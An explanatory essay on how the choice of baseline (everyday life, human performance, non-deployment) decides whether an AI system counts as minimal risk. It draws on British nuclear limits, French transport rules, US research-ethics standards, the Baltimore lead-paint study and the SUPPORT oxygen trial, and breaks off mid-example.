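# Choosing a baseline for what counts as minimal risk in AI deployment

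## The question and the three baselines

"Minimal risk" is a term that regulators, ethics committees and technology companies use for activities they consider safe enough to need little special oversight. European officials apply it to the AI systems that the EU's AI Act regulates least. Before anyone can judge whether an AI system's risk is minimal, somebody has to choose what to compare it with. US research rules, for instance, compare a study's risks with those people ordinarily encounter in daily life. The same system can count as safe under one comparison and unsafe under another, so it matters who chooses the comparison and why.

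Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. One of the clearest accounts is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of industrial safety, wrote for the general public. Strictly, under the report's definition, a statement of risk must specify an event and a period or situation, so "one in a million" is incomplete on its own.

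Some AI researchers reduce all this to one number, the expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk this way but notes that the number depends on the data, the users and the setting as well as the model, and that the same behavior can hurt one group of users more than another. HSE, by contrast, held that no single quantity can capture a risk. This matters particularly when comparing risks, because many small injuries and a rare disaster can have the same expected harm.

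A few more terms are needed. *Absolute risk* is the total probability and severity of harm from a system, compared with nothing else. A *baseline* is the situation or performance with which someone compares the system. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the two:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline

A negative result means the system is safer than the baseline. A *threshold* is the level of risk at which a decision changes, such as the level above which a regulator refuses a license. It can be a fixed number or depend on a baseline ("no worse than a nurse").

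### Everyday life, human performance and non-deployment

The *everyday-life baseline* is the level of risk people ordinarily face in daily life, but it doesn't specify whose daily life. HSE's list of annual risks of death runs from 1 in 100 for someone who rock climbs alone for five hours every weekend, through 1 in 10,000 for traffic accidents, to 1 in 10 million for lightning. Risk also varies with age. At the time, a British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, and a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance. Even a fair average would not settle what counts as minimal risk because, as HSE also observed, people demand much lower risk from other people's activities than from those they choose themselves.

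The *human-performance baseline* compares an AI system with people doing the same task, but it doesn't specify which people. They could be the average practitioner, a careful one, a specialist, or whoever is on duty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a small worked example about evaluating bids for a contract. It compares a team of one AI system and one human with a team of two humans on 200 synthetic cases. The mixed team's rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower. There was no list of correct answers, so the two humans were the standard. The result supports the claim that the new process is about as consistent as the old one, but it cannot show that either process picks the right bid.

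The *non-deployment baseline* compares deployment with what would happen if nobody used the system, including people getting no service at all. People without the system might wait for an appointment, search the web, use a rival product or give up, so it is unclear which alternative to compare against. Nobody can observe that alternative, so analysts have to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to first estimate the risk of an event such as a cyberattack without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimate how much the models add. This method works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier version of that event to use as a baseline.

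An organization can use more than one of these baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, compare them with anything from human performance to a competitor's model.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's health-advice tool causes a certain harm once in 10,000 uses. A nurse giving the same advice causes it once in 5,000 consultations. People who get no advice suffer it on one occasion in 1,000, and a comparable everyday activity leads to it on one occasion in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the harm is equally severe in every case, which is rarely true in real comparisons.

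| Baseline | Harms per 10 million occasions | Tool's marginal risk per 100,000 uses | Result for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activity | 100 | +9 | Fails |
| Nurse | 2,000 | −10 | Passes |
| No advice | 10,000 | −90 | Passes |

The tool carries ten times the risk of the everyday activity, half the risk of the nurse and a tenth of the risk of going without. Ten million uses produce 1,000 harms, whichever row of the table the company publishes in its safety report. If use doubles, the harms double too, while the marginal risk per use stays the same.

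The answers within a single row also depend on which nurse is the comparison and what users would have done without the tool. Suppose a more experienced nurse causes harm once in 20,000 consultations. The tool causes two harms in 20,000 uses, so it now fails the human-performance baseline. Going without advice would have led to twenty harms. If some users would have seen this nurse and the rest would have gone without advice, the tool adds harm overall when the share who would have seen the nurse is above about 95%, and reduces it when the share is lower.

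Some users would never have asked anyone else. A free tool attracts idle questions, and someone with no medical problem does not face a 1 in 1,000 risk by going without advice. An analyst who applies the no-advice figure to all ten million uses will therefore credit the tool with preventing harms that would never have happened.

### How older industries chose a comparison

Nuclear regulators and railway engineers met this problem long before AI developers did, and they settled on quite different answers.

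Britain's answer for nuclear power was two fixed numbers. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE replied that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from any large industrial plant. It considered a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per year "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, and in principle below them, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

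In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the handbook for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), these two figures are one person's annual risk of death from activities on a site. Ziosi and colleagues give them as risks "per plant-year", which is a very different measure. If 10,000 people each faced a risk at the upper limit, one of them would die in an average year, even though no individual's risk exceeded the limit. ONR therefore has a separate upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

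HSE's own reasoning suggests that even fixed limits depend on a choice of baseline. HSE began with workers, and found that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year was the most that any substantial group of them ordinarily accepted. It judged that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and noted that the resulting figure happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower number, it pointed to the risk of electrocution at home. The limits therefore still rest on comparisons with everyday life, including working life, but HSE made those comparisons only once. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes a similar point about cars, noting that the grounds for accepting risk listed in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, including ALARP, all require a benchmark. The advantage of a fixed limit is that it does not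 loosen automatically when the world becomes more dangerous.

It can also mislead people into thinking they can stop reducing risk once they reach the lower figure. ONR lets its inspectors stop asking for improvements at that point, but the law requires the operator to go further if that is reasonably practicable. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps both numbers but now calls the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level" and explicitly warns against reading it as a target.

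European transport instead made the comparison itself the rule. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) means that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. French law now includes the principle under the name GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), and EU rail rules contain a similar one, which the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes as comparison with a "similar reference system". The baseline here is an existing technology, but when a new system replaces a human driver, the same rule becomes a human-performance baseline.

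Applying this test is mostly a matter of deciding what counts as "the existing one" and what "overall" permits. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French guided-transport safety authority, has detailed rules on both. If engineers use a reference system, it must have been in service for at least two years with a good safety record. They must compare metros with metros and trams with trams. The comparison must also account for improvements in good practice since the reference system opened, so that an old line does not hold standards down. Engineers may offset a weakness in one part of the design with a strength in another, but they may not offset a higher risk of derailment with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians, because STRMTG treats accidents that can injure many people at once separately from accidents to individuals.

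A new tram line may draw people out of their cars. If the tram is safer than driving, the line saves lives even when it is somewhat less safe than other trams. STRMTG does not let engineers count this benefit, on the grounds that doing so would inevitably lower the safety of future systems, since a tram can be safer than driving and still be fairly unsafe. This bears directly on AI because France, in effect, considered a non-deployment baseline and rejected it.

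The obvious objection is that a city that turns down the slightly worse tram leaves its residents in traffic, where some of them will die. Both sides have a point, but their concerns partly differ, since STRMTG is protecting a standard across many projects over decades and the objector is considering this city's passengers. How much weight each concern deserves probably depends on whether a better tram is actually available. A similar argument arises over AI systems for people who currently get no service.

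GAMAB also requires a predecessor. For innovations without a comparable reference system, STRMTG requires an explicit risk analysis, so absolute risk has to be considered again.

### Minimal, acceptable, justified

A risk's size does not settle whether it is acceptable. HSE gives the example of childbirth. When it wrote, the average chance of a woman dying as a result of having a child was about 1 in 13,000, well above the level that HSE called broadly acceptable for an industrial plant. A woman who wants a child still accepts this risk because, for her, the benefit justifies it. HSE also attached conditions to its one-in-a-million figure, requiring some benefit and proper precautions even when the risk is that small. A factory that exposed its neighbors to a tiny risk for no reason could not justify doing so.

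"Minimal" describes the size of a risk relative to a baseline. "Acceptable" records a decision, and HSE reserved the word for risks that people are prepared to take more or less as they are. It used "tolerable" for a risk that people live with to secure a benefit, while they keep it under review and reduce it where they can. "Justified by benefits" is a claim about what people get in return for a risk, and those people may not be the ones who bear it. A dam, for example, endangers those who live below it and supplies others far away. HSE thought that Parliament and the public should weigh such benefits against the risks, and that a regulator's job was to tell them honestly what the risks were.

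These judgments are easiest to confuse when the baseline is non-deployment. The hypothetical advice tool causes one harm in every 10,000 uses, a tenth of the risk of going without advice. That comparison mostly measures how much the tool helps people who had no advice before. It could be an excellent reason to deploy the tool, but it is a weak reason to call the risk minimal and skip the checks that this rate of harm would otherwise call for.

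## Everyday life as the yardstick in US research rules

The United States has had a legal definition of minimal risk since 1981, and it uses the everyday-life baseline. The definition is part of the Common Rule, the federal rules on research with human subjects. Institutional review boards (IRBs), committees usually based at the institution doing the research, apply it when deciding whether a study may begin.

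eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government's online edition of the rules, has the current wording. A study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are no greater than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or during "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". So there are two yardsticks. The definition has no figures for either, and it leaves open whose daily life and whose examinations it means.

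### What depends on the label

If a minimal-risk study also falls into one of the categories on a published list, the IRB's chair or a single experienced member can approve it without a meeting of the full board, and the board normally doesn't have to review it again every year. An IRB may also waive informed consent for a minimal-risk study if other conditions hold. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research*, an article on trials with newborn babies, calls minimal risk the first and most decisive of the conditions for a waiver. That condition matters a great deal for experiments on people who don't know they are taking part, as in some online studies.

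The minimal-risk label matters most in research with children. Children can't legally consent, so the rules cap the risk researchers may expose them to for other people's benefit. If the risk is minimal, researchers may enroll healthy children who will get nothing from the study, and one parent's permission can be enough, along with the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. If the risk is a "minor increase" over minimal, the study must be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about a disorder or condition the children have, and both parents must normally agree. If the risk is higher still and the study offers the child no prospect of direct benefit, only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can approve it, after consulting experts and inviting public comment.

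### How "healthy children" dropped out

The definition was less vague when a national commission on research ethics proposed it in 1977. It compared a study's risks with those in the daily lives and routine examinations "of healthy children". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) left those words out of its 1981 rule. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004), the rule's preamble referred instead to the daily life "of the subjects of the research". That phrase is not in the rule itself either. The National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) adds that HHS wrote the preamble's wording in response to public comments.

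This is odd, because the drafters evidently knew how to specify whose experience sets the standard, and did so elsewhere in the same rules. The definition for research on prisoners refers to "healthy persons", and IRBs must also check that volunteers outside prison would accept similar risks. But in studies of children that involve a minor increase over minimal risk, the procedures must be reasonably commensurate with what the participating children already experience or can expect to experience.

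In 2014 the National Research Council's committee recommended adding "the general population" to the definition, with guidance explaining that this meant healthy people living in safe environments. Federal agencies kept the old wording when they revised the Common Rule in 2017, and it was still in force in June 2026.

### Measuring the standard

If "daily life" were a clear standard, experienced reviewers should mostly agree about which procedures meet it. Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), tested this with a telephone survey. They reached 188 IRB chairs between May and August 2002, or 84% of those eligible, and asked them to classify procedures that researchers might perform on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Some of the results were:

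| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscles' electrical activity) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

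The remaining chairs didn't know or didn't answer. The blood draw was the only procedure that a majority rated as minimal risk. More than a quarter of the chairs thought an allergy skin test was too risky for an IRB to approve without a benefit to the child, while two thirds thought an IRB could approve it. Allergy tests are also routine medical tests, so they arguably should have easily counted as minimal risk under the second yardstick.

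Paying more attention to the definition doesn't seem to solve the problem. About 62% of the chairs said they relied on it "a great deal". Their odds of putting a blood draw in a higher risk category were 2.7 times those of chairs who relied on it very little or not at all. Chairs aged 60 or over were more likely than those under 50 to choose a lower category for several procedures, even though a chair's age has no bearing on an 11-year-old's daily life.

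Chairs answered the survey's hypothetical questions by phone, and the Institute of Medicine thought they might have agreed more about real studies. But the Institute also cited a 1981 survey of pediatric researchers and department chairs in which answers varied about as much. Asked about puncturing the eardrum of a child up to one year old, 14% called the risk minimal or less, 46% a minor increase over minimal, and 40% more than that.

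One source of disagreement is how to combine probability with severity. The National Research Council found evidence that many boards focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. It quoted a scholar's phrase for this, concern for "the eggshell participant." The board imagines the most fragile person who could enroll and treats that person's risk as everyone's.

### A drug study and a car journey

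The drug study in the last row of the table is the easiest to compare with daily life, because its only harm is death and the probability of death is known. Shah and colleagues put a child's risk of death on one rush-hour car trip across town at about 1 in 100,000, the same as in the drug study. Since riding in a car is an ordinary activity, the 59% of chairs who placed the study far above minimal risk were mistaken by this standard.

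A year later Wendler, Belsky and colleagues (2005) published a more careful estimate in *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, had also been the principal investigator of the survey. Using accident and injury statistics, his team found that car trips carry the highest risk of death that healthy children ordinarily face. For children of 14 and under, an average trip carried a risk of about 0.06 deaths per million, and a riskier but still ordinary trip about 0.6 per million. These figures are far lower than the one in the survey article, and they change the result:

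| Risk of death on one car trip | Trips that equal the drug study (10 deaths per million) |
|---|---|
| 10 per million (rush-hour figure in the 2004 survey) | 1 |
| 0.6 per million (riskier ordinary trip, 2005) | about 17 |
| 0.06 per million (average trip, 2005) | about 167 |

The majority of chairs may have been right after all. All three rows use a healthy child's car ride as the baseline, and the drug study either barely passes or fails by a factor of 167, depending on which estimate of that ride's risk the board uses.

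The comparison also depends on the unit. If a child takes three car trips a day, the drug study adds about as much risk of death as eight weeks of average trips. The definition neither excludes eight weeks of car trips from "daily life" nor specifies one trip as the right unit. HSE's point that a statement of risk must specify a period applies to the baseline as much as to the risk compared with it.

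The comparison with everyday life can give different results for different harms. Wendler's team also estimated that a million instances of playing basketball lead to about 1,900 injuries, including some 180 broken bones. A study that broke bones at that rate would carry the same fracture risk as playing basketball, but most IRBs would presumably still reject it. To apply the method fairly, a board ought to compare each harm with everyday harms of similar severity, so that a low risk of death doesn't offset a high risk of fractures. It would then have to decide what to do when a study passes on one and fails on the other.

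The limit is also per participant, so enrolling more children raises the expected number of deaths without making the study any less "minimal".

*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a 2026 article about studies that deliberately infect volunteers, notes that there is still no agreed figure for "greater than minimal" risk. One option it considers is to start from the trials that boards have already approved. Fewer than 0.2% reported serious adverse events, and none of these caused death or permanent damage. This baseline is measurable, but it depends on what earlier boards allowed. If each board allows a little more risk than the last, the limit rises without anyone deciding to raise it. This is *risk creep*, an increase in total risk through many small steps, each of which looks acceptable next to the one before.

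### Whose daily life?

The *uniform standard* compares a study's risks with those in the life of an ordinary, healthy person, whoever the participants are, while the *participant-relative standard* compares them with the risks in the participants' own lives. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman made the best-known case against the participant-relative standard. Children in a polluted or violent neighborhood face more risk every day than children in a safe one, and children with cancer undergo far harsher examinations than healthy children do. If their own lives are the baseline, researchers may expose them to more risk and still call it minimal. Children who already face the most hardship could then also bear most of the risks of research.

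Most writers on the question agree with her. Nelson and Ross (2005) defended a single standard for all children. In *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*, Różyńska (2025) reports that US advisory committees and the Food and Drug Administration have taken the same side. She also quotes international guidelines from 2016 that warn against exposing people to greater research risks because they are poor, and that mention poor road safety as an example. That example fits the car comparison rather well, because if boards used local accident rates, a country could raise the permitted risk of its medical research by neglecting its roads.

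Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, pointed out that a daily-life standard would seem to permit enormous risks to children in war-torn areas. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this problem by referring to the daily lives of people "in a stable society".

The uniform standard usually allows for age, because children start everyday activities such as cycling and driving at different ages. Wendler's team found that an average car trip was about seven times as deadly for someone aged 15 to 19 as for a younger child. A board that followed these figures strictly would let researchers expose a 16-year-old to about seven times as much risk as a younger child.

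The participant-relative standard has fewer defenders, but their arguments have merit. Snyder, Miller and Gray (2011) argued that the objections to it are weaker than most commentators assume, using a possible HIV vaccine trial among South African adolescents as their example. A limit based on life in safe places may block research where a disease is most common, which would deny the research to the people who need the vaccine. Freedman, Fuks and Weijer (1993) argued that boards' duty to protect participants would guard against abuse. That puts a lot of trust in boards, whose members may be impressed by a study's importance or the investigator's reputation.

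There are also people for whom the uniform standard is simply hard to apply. A premature baby spends daily life in intensive care, and a comparison with a healthy baby at home tells a board little about what an extra procedure would do. (Whether the right comparison is then with the baby's ordinary treatment became a public dispute over a trial called SUPPORT.)

Part of this disagreement seems to come from confusing how much risk researchers may add with how risky a given procedure is for a given child. In the survey of IRB chairs, only 2% classed a lumbar puncture without sedation as minimal risk for healthy children, but 6% did so for sick children who had already had many. Shah and colleagues took this as a sign that some chairs were using sick children's lives as the baseline. That may be true, but a child who has had the procedure ten times might also be less frightened by the eleventh,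 or more frightened. In either case the procedure carries a different risk for that child, and a board can account for this while applying the same limit on added risk to everyone, without accepting that a child who has suffered a lot may be made to suffer more.

### Other yardsticks

The bioethicist Ariella Binik rejects both standards. In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* (2014), she proposed comparing a study's risks with those faced by children who are "not unduly burdened" by their daily lives. She means children who fare well, with a high degree of goods such as health, play, close relationships and happiness. This addresses a weakness in the phrase "healthy children", since a healthy child can still live with violence or persistent bullying. It also makes the standard openly moral, because somebody has to decide which children are faring well before looking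 up their risks, and accident statistics aren't broken down that way.

A simpler proposal, from Resnik (2005) in *Eliminating the daily life risks standard from the definition of minimal risk*, is to delete daily life from the definition and keep only the comparison with routine physical or psychological examinations. Doctors know fairly well what a check-up involves, so boards should reach more consistent decisions, which Resnik thinks matters for fairness. But the survey's results for allergy tests suggest that boards would still disagree about routine procedures. The proposal also doesn't settle whose routine examinations should count, and those for a child with leukemia are very different from those for a healthy child.

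Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, raises a deeper objection to basing the minimal-risk limit on medical examinations. A doctor examines a child to help that child, and the benefit justifies the small risk involved. The minimal-risk limit, however, applies to studies that don't benefit the child, and Binik questions why risks justified by such a benefit should set the limit for risks that offer none.

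European law has a more serious version of this problem. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, a trial that offers no direct benefit to the children or incapacitated adults in it may pose only minimal risk "in comparison with the standard treatment" of their condition. Różyńska shows that this can mean at least three things. For example, if the standard treatment for a cancer seriously harms 1 patient in 100, the trial's risk might have to be about the same, far lower, or at most slightly higher. In 2017, an expert group advising on the regulation chose a version of the first reading, saying that the trial's risks should be "reasonably commensurate" with the treatment's.

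On all three readings, a harsher treatment raises the limit, so the sickest patients get the least protection. The comparison also doesn't work when a disease has no standard treatment or has several, or when the participants are healthy. Różyńska's strongest objection, which Binik also makes to check-ups, is that patients accept dangerous treatments because they hope to get better, and a trial of this kind doesn't offer them that hope.

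Różyńska would drop the comparison entirely and limit absolute risk instead. On her definition, a trial poses minimal risk if it is very unlikely to cause serious or moderate harm and researchers have taken adequate steps to make small harms unlikely. Since "very unlikely" is vague too, she would add a list of example procedures and update it as evidence comes in. Existing lists show that this would help, though they don't always match. The Council of Europe counts a single CT scan as minimal risk, while 2008 EU recommendations put it one category higher.

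### The Baltimore lead-paint study

The dispute over whose life counts can sound academic. A study of lead paint in Baltimore shows what it can mean for actual families.

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency awarded a contract to the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a research institute associated with Johns Hopkins University, to test cheaper ways of reducing lead hazards in homes. The reason, according to Morse (2003) in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, was that fully removing the hazard cost too much relative to the value of houses in poor areas, and many landlords were abandoning these houses.

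The Court of Appeals of Maryland's *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001) describes how researchers had landlords carry out different levels of partial repair on houses. The plan gave families with young children priority for the vacant houses. Over two years, the researchers measured the lead dust in each house and the lead in the children's blood. The children were healthy when the study began. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that lead dust remained or came back after similar repairs. The consent forms didn't clearly explain that the researchers would judge the repairs partly by how much lead got into the children's blood.

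Two families sued, and lower courts dismissed their cases, ruling that KKI had no legal duty to warn them. The Court of Appeals disagreed and sent both cases back for trial. It did not decide whether the study had harmed either child, but it compared the children to canaries in a mine and held that parents could not consent to putting a child at risk in research of this kind. When it refused to reconsider in October 2001, it explained that by "risk" it had not meant the minimal risk that comes with any activity. So even a court appalled by the study needed something like the everyday-life baseline.

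The judges were ruling on researchers' duties and didn't choose between the two standards, which would lead to different conclusions about the study. If the baseline is the daily life of families who could afford only old, run-down housing, lead dust was already part of it, and a partly repaired house adds nothing to that risk and may reduce it. If the baseline is the daily life of a healthy child in a home without lead, living in a partly repaired house is far outside it. The children in the study's control group lived in modern urban housing and could have supplied this second baseline.

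The review board's concern was with the control children. In a 1992 letter quoted by the court, the board pointed out that federal guidelines restrict the use of healthy children as controls when they get no benefit. It suggested that the researchers describe these children as benefiting, because their families would learn whether safe housing was enough to keep lead levels down. The study did nothing to these children except draw their blood, the only procedure that most IRB chairs would later class as minimal risk.

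KKI's defenders can reply that it didn't put the lead in the houses, and that many of the houses would have had no repairs without the study. This argument uses a non-deployment baseline, and it is a serious one for families who already lived in the houses. It is weaker for families who moved in during the study, because they might otherwise have rented somewhere safer, or somewhere worse. In both cases, using this baseline means taking the landlords' unwillingness to pay for full repairs as given, even though that unwillingness was why these children's daily lives were dangerous.

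### Does living with a risk justify adding another?

Even if everyone agreed on whose daily life to use and had perfect data about it, there would still be a gap in the argument. The fact that people live with the risk of car journeys doesn't show that it is all right to expose them to another risk of the same size.

In his influential paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that societies work out by trial and error roughly how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. If so, analysts can infer what is acceptable from accident statistics on the risks people already tolerate. He compared deaths per hour of exposure across activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose the activity themselves.

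That finding is a problem for using daily life as the limit on risk in research on children. Some of the risks a family faces in a week are chosen. If choice makes so large a difference, a risk that a researcher exposes a child to is not equivalent to a chosen one, even if it is the same size.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's starting assumption. They asked people for their preferences instead of inferring them from statistics. Participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how safe each ought to be. They thought many of the risks they were living with were too high. A risk that people accept in practice may therefore not be acceptable to them. They may not know about it, or may know but be unable to afford the alternative. Baltimore's tenants lived with lead paint, but it would be wrong to infer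 that they approved of it.

One reply is that research often replaces a daily risk instead of adding to it. Freedman, Fuks and Weijer argued that a child who is in a clinic for an hour is not on a playground for that hour, so if the two are equally risky, the child is no worse off. This works for a blood test but, as Binik notes, not for a drug that is still in the child's body when she goes cycling afterwards, because she then faces both risks at once. Freedman and colleagues had only claimed that the risks replace each other "to a degree". The child also misses the fun of the playground.

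In her own, more ambitious reply, Binik accepts the psychological evidence that people are bad at estimating everyday risks. Wendler thinks this evidence undermines the moral significance of the risks people ignore, but Binik thinks it shows that people care about more than risk. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery store think about whether they need groceries, and most would still go if they learned that driving was more dangerous than they had thought. She thinks everyday risks are reasonable to accept for the sake of a life worth living, at least for children whose lives go well, and that a community may accept such risks to pursue valuable things, including medical research.

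One objection is that people accept everyday risks because they get something in return. Binik answers that children often run small risks for other people's sake, for instance when they come along on a parent's work errand or sort the family's recycling. That seems right, but it means that whether a risk is acceptable depends mostly on the value of the activity, such as the good done by recycling, rather than on the size of the risk. Binik more or less accepts this. She calls any purely numerical limit somewhat arbitrary, and says that evidence about risk should inform the standard without being its main guide. The federal definition, by contrast, compares only the probability and magnitude of harm.

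The comparison with daily life is easier to defend as a way to limit risks than as a way to justify them. Daily life can give people a sense of scale, and a cap at that level keeps researchers from asking too much of any one child, even for a very good cause. But the cap applies to each study separately, so a child who enrolled in ten could take on ten times the risk without any board breaking the rule.

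The Common Rule mostly treats the comparison this way. Before approving any study, an IRB must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. A study too badly designed to produce any knowledge would fail that test, even if taking part were no more dangerous than driving to the clinic.

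## The SUPPORT trial and the risk of ordinary care

Very premature babies face far more danger than people normally face in daily life, and no study of their treatment could look safe if researchers had to count all of it. The Common Rule therefore uses a second baseline when an IRB weighs a study's risks against its benefits. The IRB must leave out the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway and count only the difference in risk between being in the study and being outside it. This is the research version of the non-deployment baseline, with ordinary medical care as the usual alternative.

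The comparison is easy if every patient outside the study gets the same treatment, but when doctors disagree about the best treatment, what a patient would have received depends on the doctor. This problem was at the center of a long dispute over SUPPORT, a US trial of oxygen levels in extremely premature babies.

### Two halves of an accepted range

Too much oxygen can damage the growing blood vessels in a premature baby's eyes and cause retinopathy of prematurity, a disease that can lead to blindness. Too little can cause brain damage or death. In the 1950s doctors cut back sharply on oxygen and far fewer children went blind, but by a 1973 estimate that HHS later cited, some 16 babies may have died from the restriction for each case of blindness it prevented. By the time of SUPPORT, accepted practice was to keep a baby's oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that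 carries oxygen, between 85% and 95%, but nobody knew which part of that range was best.

*Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Carlo, Finer and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers tried to find out. Between February 2005 and February 2009, they enrolled 1,316 infants born after 24 to 27 completed weeks of pregnancy and randomly assigned each to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%. They used altered monitors so that hospital staff wouldn't know which group a baby was in. Staff aimed for a displayed reading of 88–92% for every baby, but a reading of 90% meant a true level of 87% in the lower-target group and 93% in the higher-target group. The monitors gradually went back to showing true values below 84% and above 96%.

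The researchers expected more infants to survive without severe eye disease in the lower group. The results were:

| Outcome | Lower target (85–89%) | Higher target (91–95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving the hospital | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
| Severe retinopathy among survivors | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |
| Either of these | 171 of 605 (28.3%) | 198 of 616 (32.1%) |

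The difference in the trial's main outcome, shown in the last row, was not statistically significant. The differences in the first two rows were significant and ran in opposite directions. Carlo and colleagues estimated about one additional death for every two cases of severe retinopathy that the lower target prevented.

The evidence on deaths from this trial alone was borderline, since a second analysis that accounted for when infants died fell just short of significance. In December 2010, safety monitors pooled the SUPPORT data with data from very similar trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Infants with the higher oxygen target were again more likely to survive, and the British and Australian trials stopped early. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*, which reviews the combined results of all five trials, reports higher mortality with the lower target and more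 retinopathy with the higher one, but no difference in severe visual impairment. International bodies now suggest a target of 90–95%.

### What the parents were told

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule. In May 2011, according to the HHS inspector general, OHRP received an email alleging that the SUPPORT trial was unethical and that the researchers had not obtained informed consent. In March 2013, OHRP concluded that the trial had broken the rule's consent requirements because the consent forms did not describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death.

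Parents had signed consent forms, but the template for those forms said that, because all the treatments were standard care, there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". The form at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site for this part of the trial, listed less eye disease as a possible benefit of the lower target but didn't list more eye disease as a risk of the higher one. The only risk it gave for the oxygen part of the study was skin damage under the monitor's sensor. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, analyzed the forms itself and also concluded that the researchers had not told parents about the dangers.

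Judging the forms by later results would be unfair. In a follow-up letter that June, OHRP (2013) accepted that the investigators had not expected a difference in deaths, and that no clear recent evidence pointed to one within the accepted range. It also stressed that it had never considered the design unethical. But doctors were worried about deaths at low oxygen levels, and resolving that question was a core reason for the trial. In 2005, researchers running a sister trial in New Zealand had warned parents that too little oxygen might make a baby less likely to survive. OHRP thought that similar wording in Alabama would probably have avoided its finding about death and brain damage.

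### Standard care as a baseline

The trial's defenders included the bioethicists David Magnus, Arthur Caplan and John Lantos. A central defense of the trial was that every infant had a target within the range doctors already used. On this view, a baby in the trial got ordinary care, and the risks of ordinary care come from being born three months early. Some of the investigators went further and suggested in a 2012 article that one could argue for running such a trial without parents' consent. They drew on an earlier proposal to allow this when a study adds minimal risk compared with the alternative treatment and a reasonable person would have no preference between the treatments.

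OHRP objected to treating the whole range as the baseline, because a baby outside the trial is treated by a particular doctor, who may avoid parts of that range. Tufts Medical Center, one of the trial's sites, ordinarily kept oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. OHRP reasoned that if the trial hit its targets, an infant who enrolled there had more than a 25% chance of being treated at 85–88%, which was otherwise quite unlikely. Even at a hospital that allowed the full range and aimed for the middle, enrolling could nearly double an infant's chance of being near one of the extremes.

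The effect on an individual infant can be large even if the average risk doesn't change at all. Suppose there are two accepted treatments, A and B. Of every 100 infants who get A, 6 die and 2 go blind. Of every 100 who get B, 2 die and 6 go blind. Half of all doctors use A and half use B. Researchers enroll 200 infants, 100 from each group of doctors, and toss a coin for each one. These numbers are invented. On average, the trial would have this effect:

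| Doctor would have used | Coin assigns | Infants | Risk of death | Risk of blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50 | stays at 6% | stays at 2% |
| A | B | 50 | falls from 6% to 2% | rises from 2% to 6% |
| B | A | 50 | rises from 2% to 6% | falls from 6% to 2% |
| B | B | 50 | stays at 2% | stays at 6% |

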